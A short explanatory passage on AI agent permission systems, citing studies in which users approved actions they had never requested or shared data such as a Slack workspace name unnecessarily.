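AC4A's safer settings, Wu's predictor and AgenticOS all leave the hard cases to a person. The reunion email is a good reason to do this, since the user may be the only one who knows the sender. But Yan's participants approved many actions they had never requested, and Wu's participants often couldn't tell which data a tool needed. Ana would probably recognise her accountant's address in a prompt. She might have more trouble judging a request for her "workspace name", a detail used by the messaging service Slack. Wu's participants shared it unnecessarily 89% of the time.
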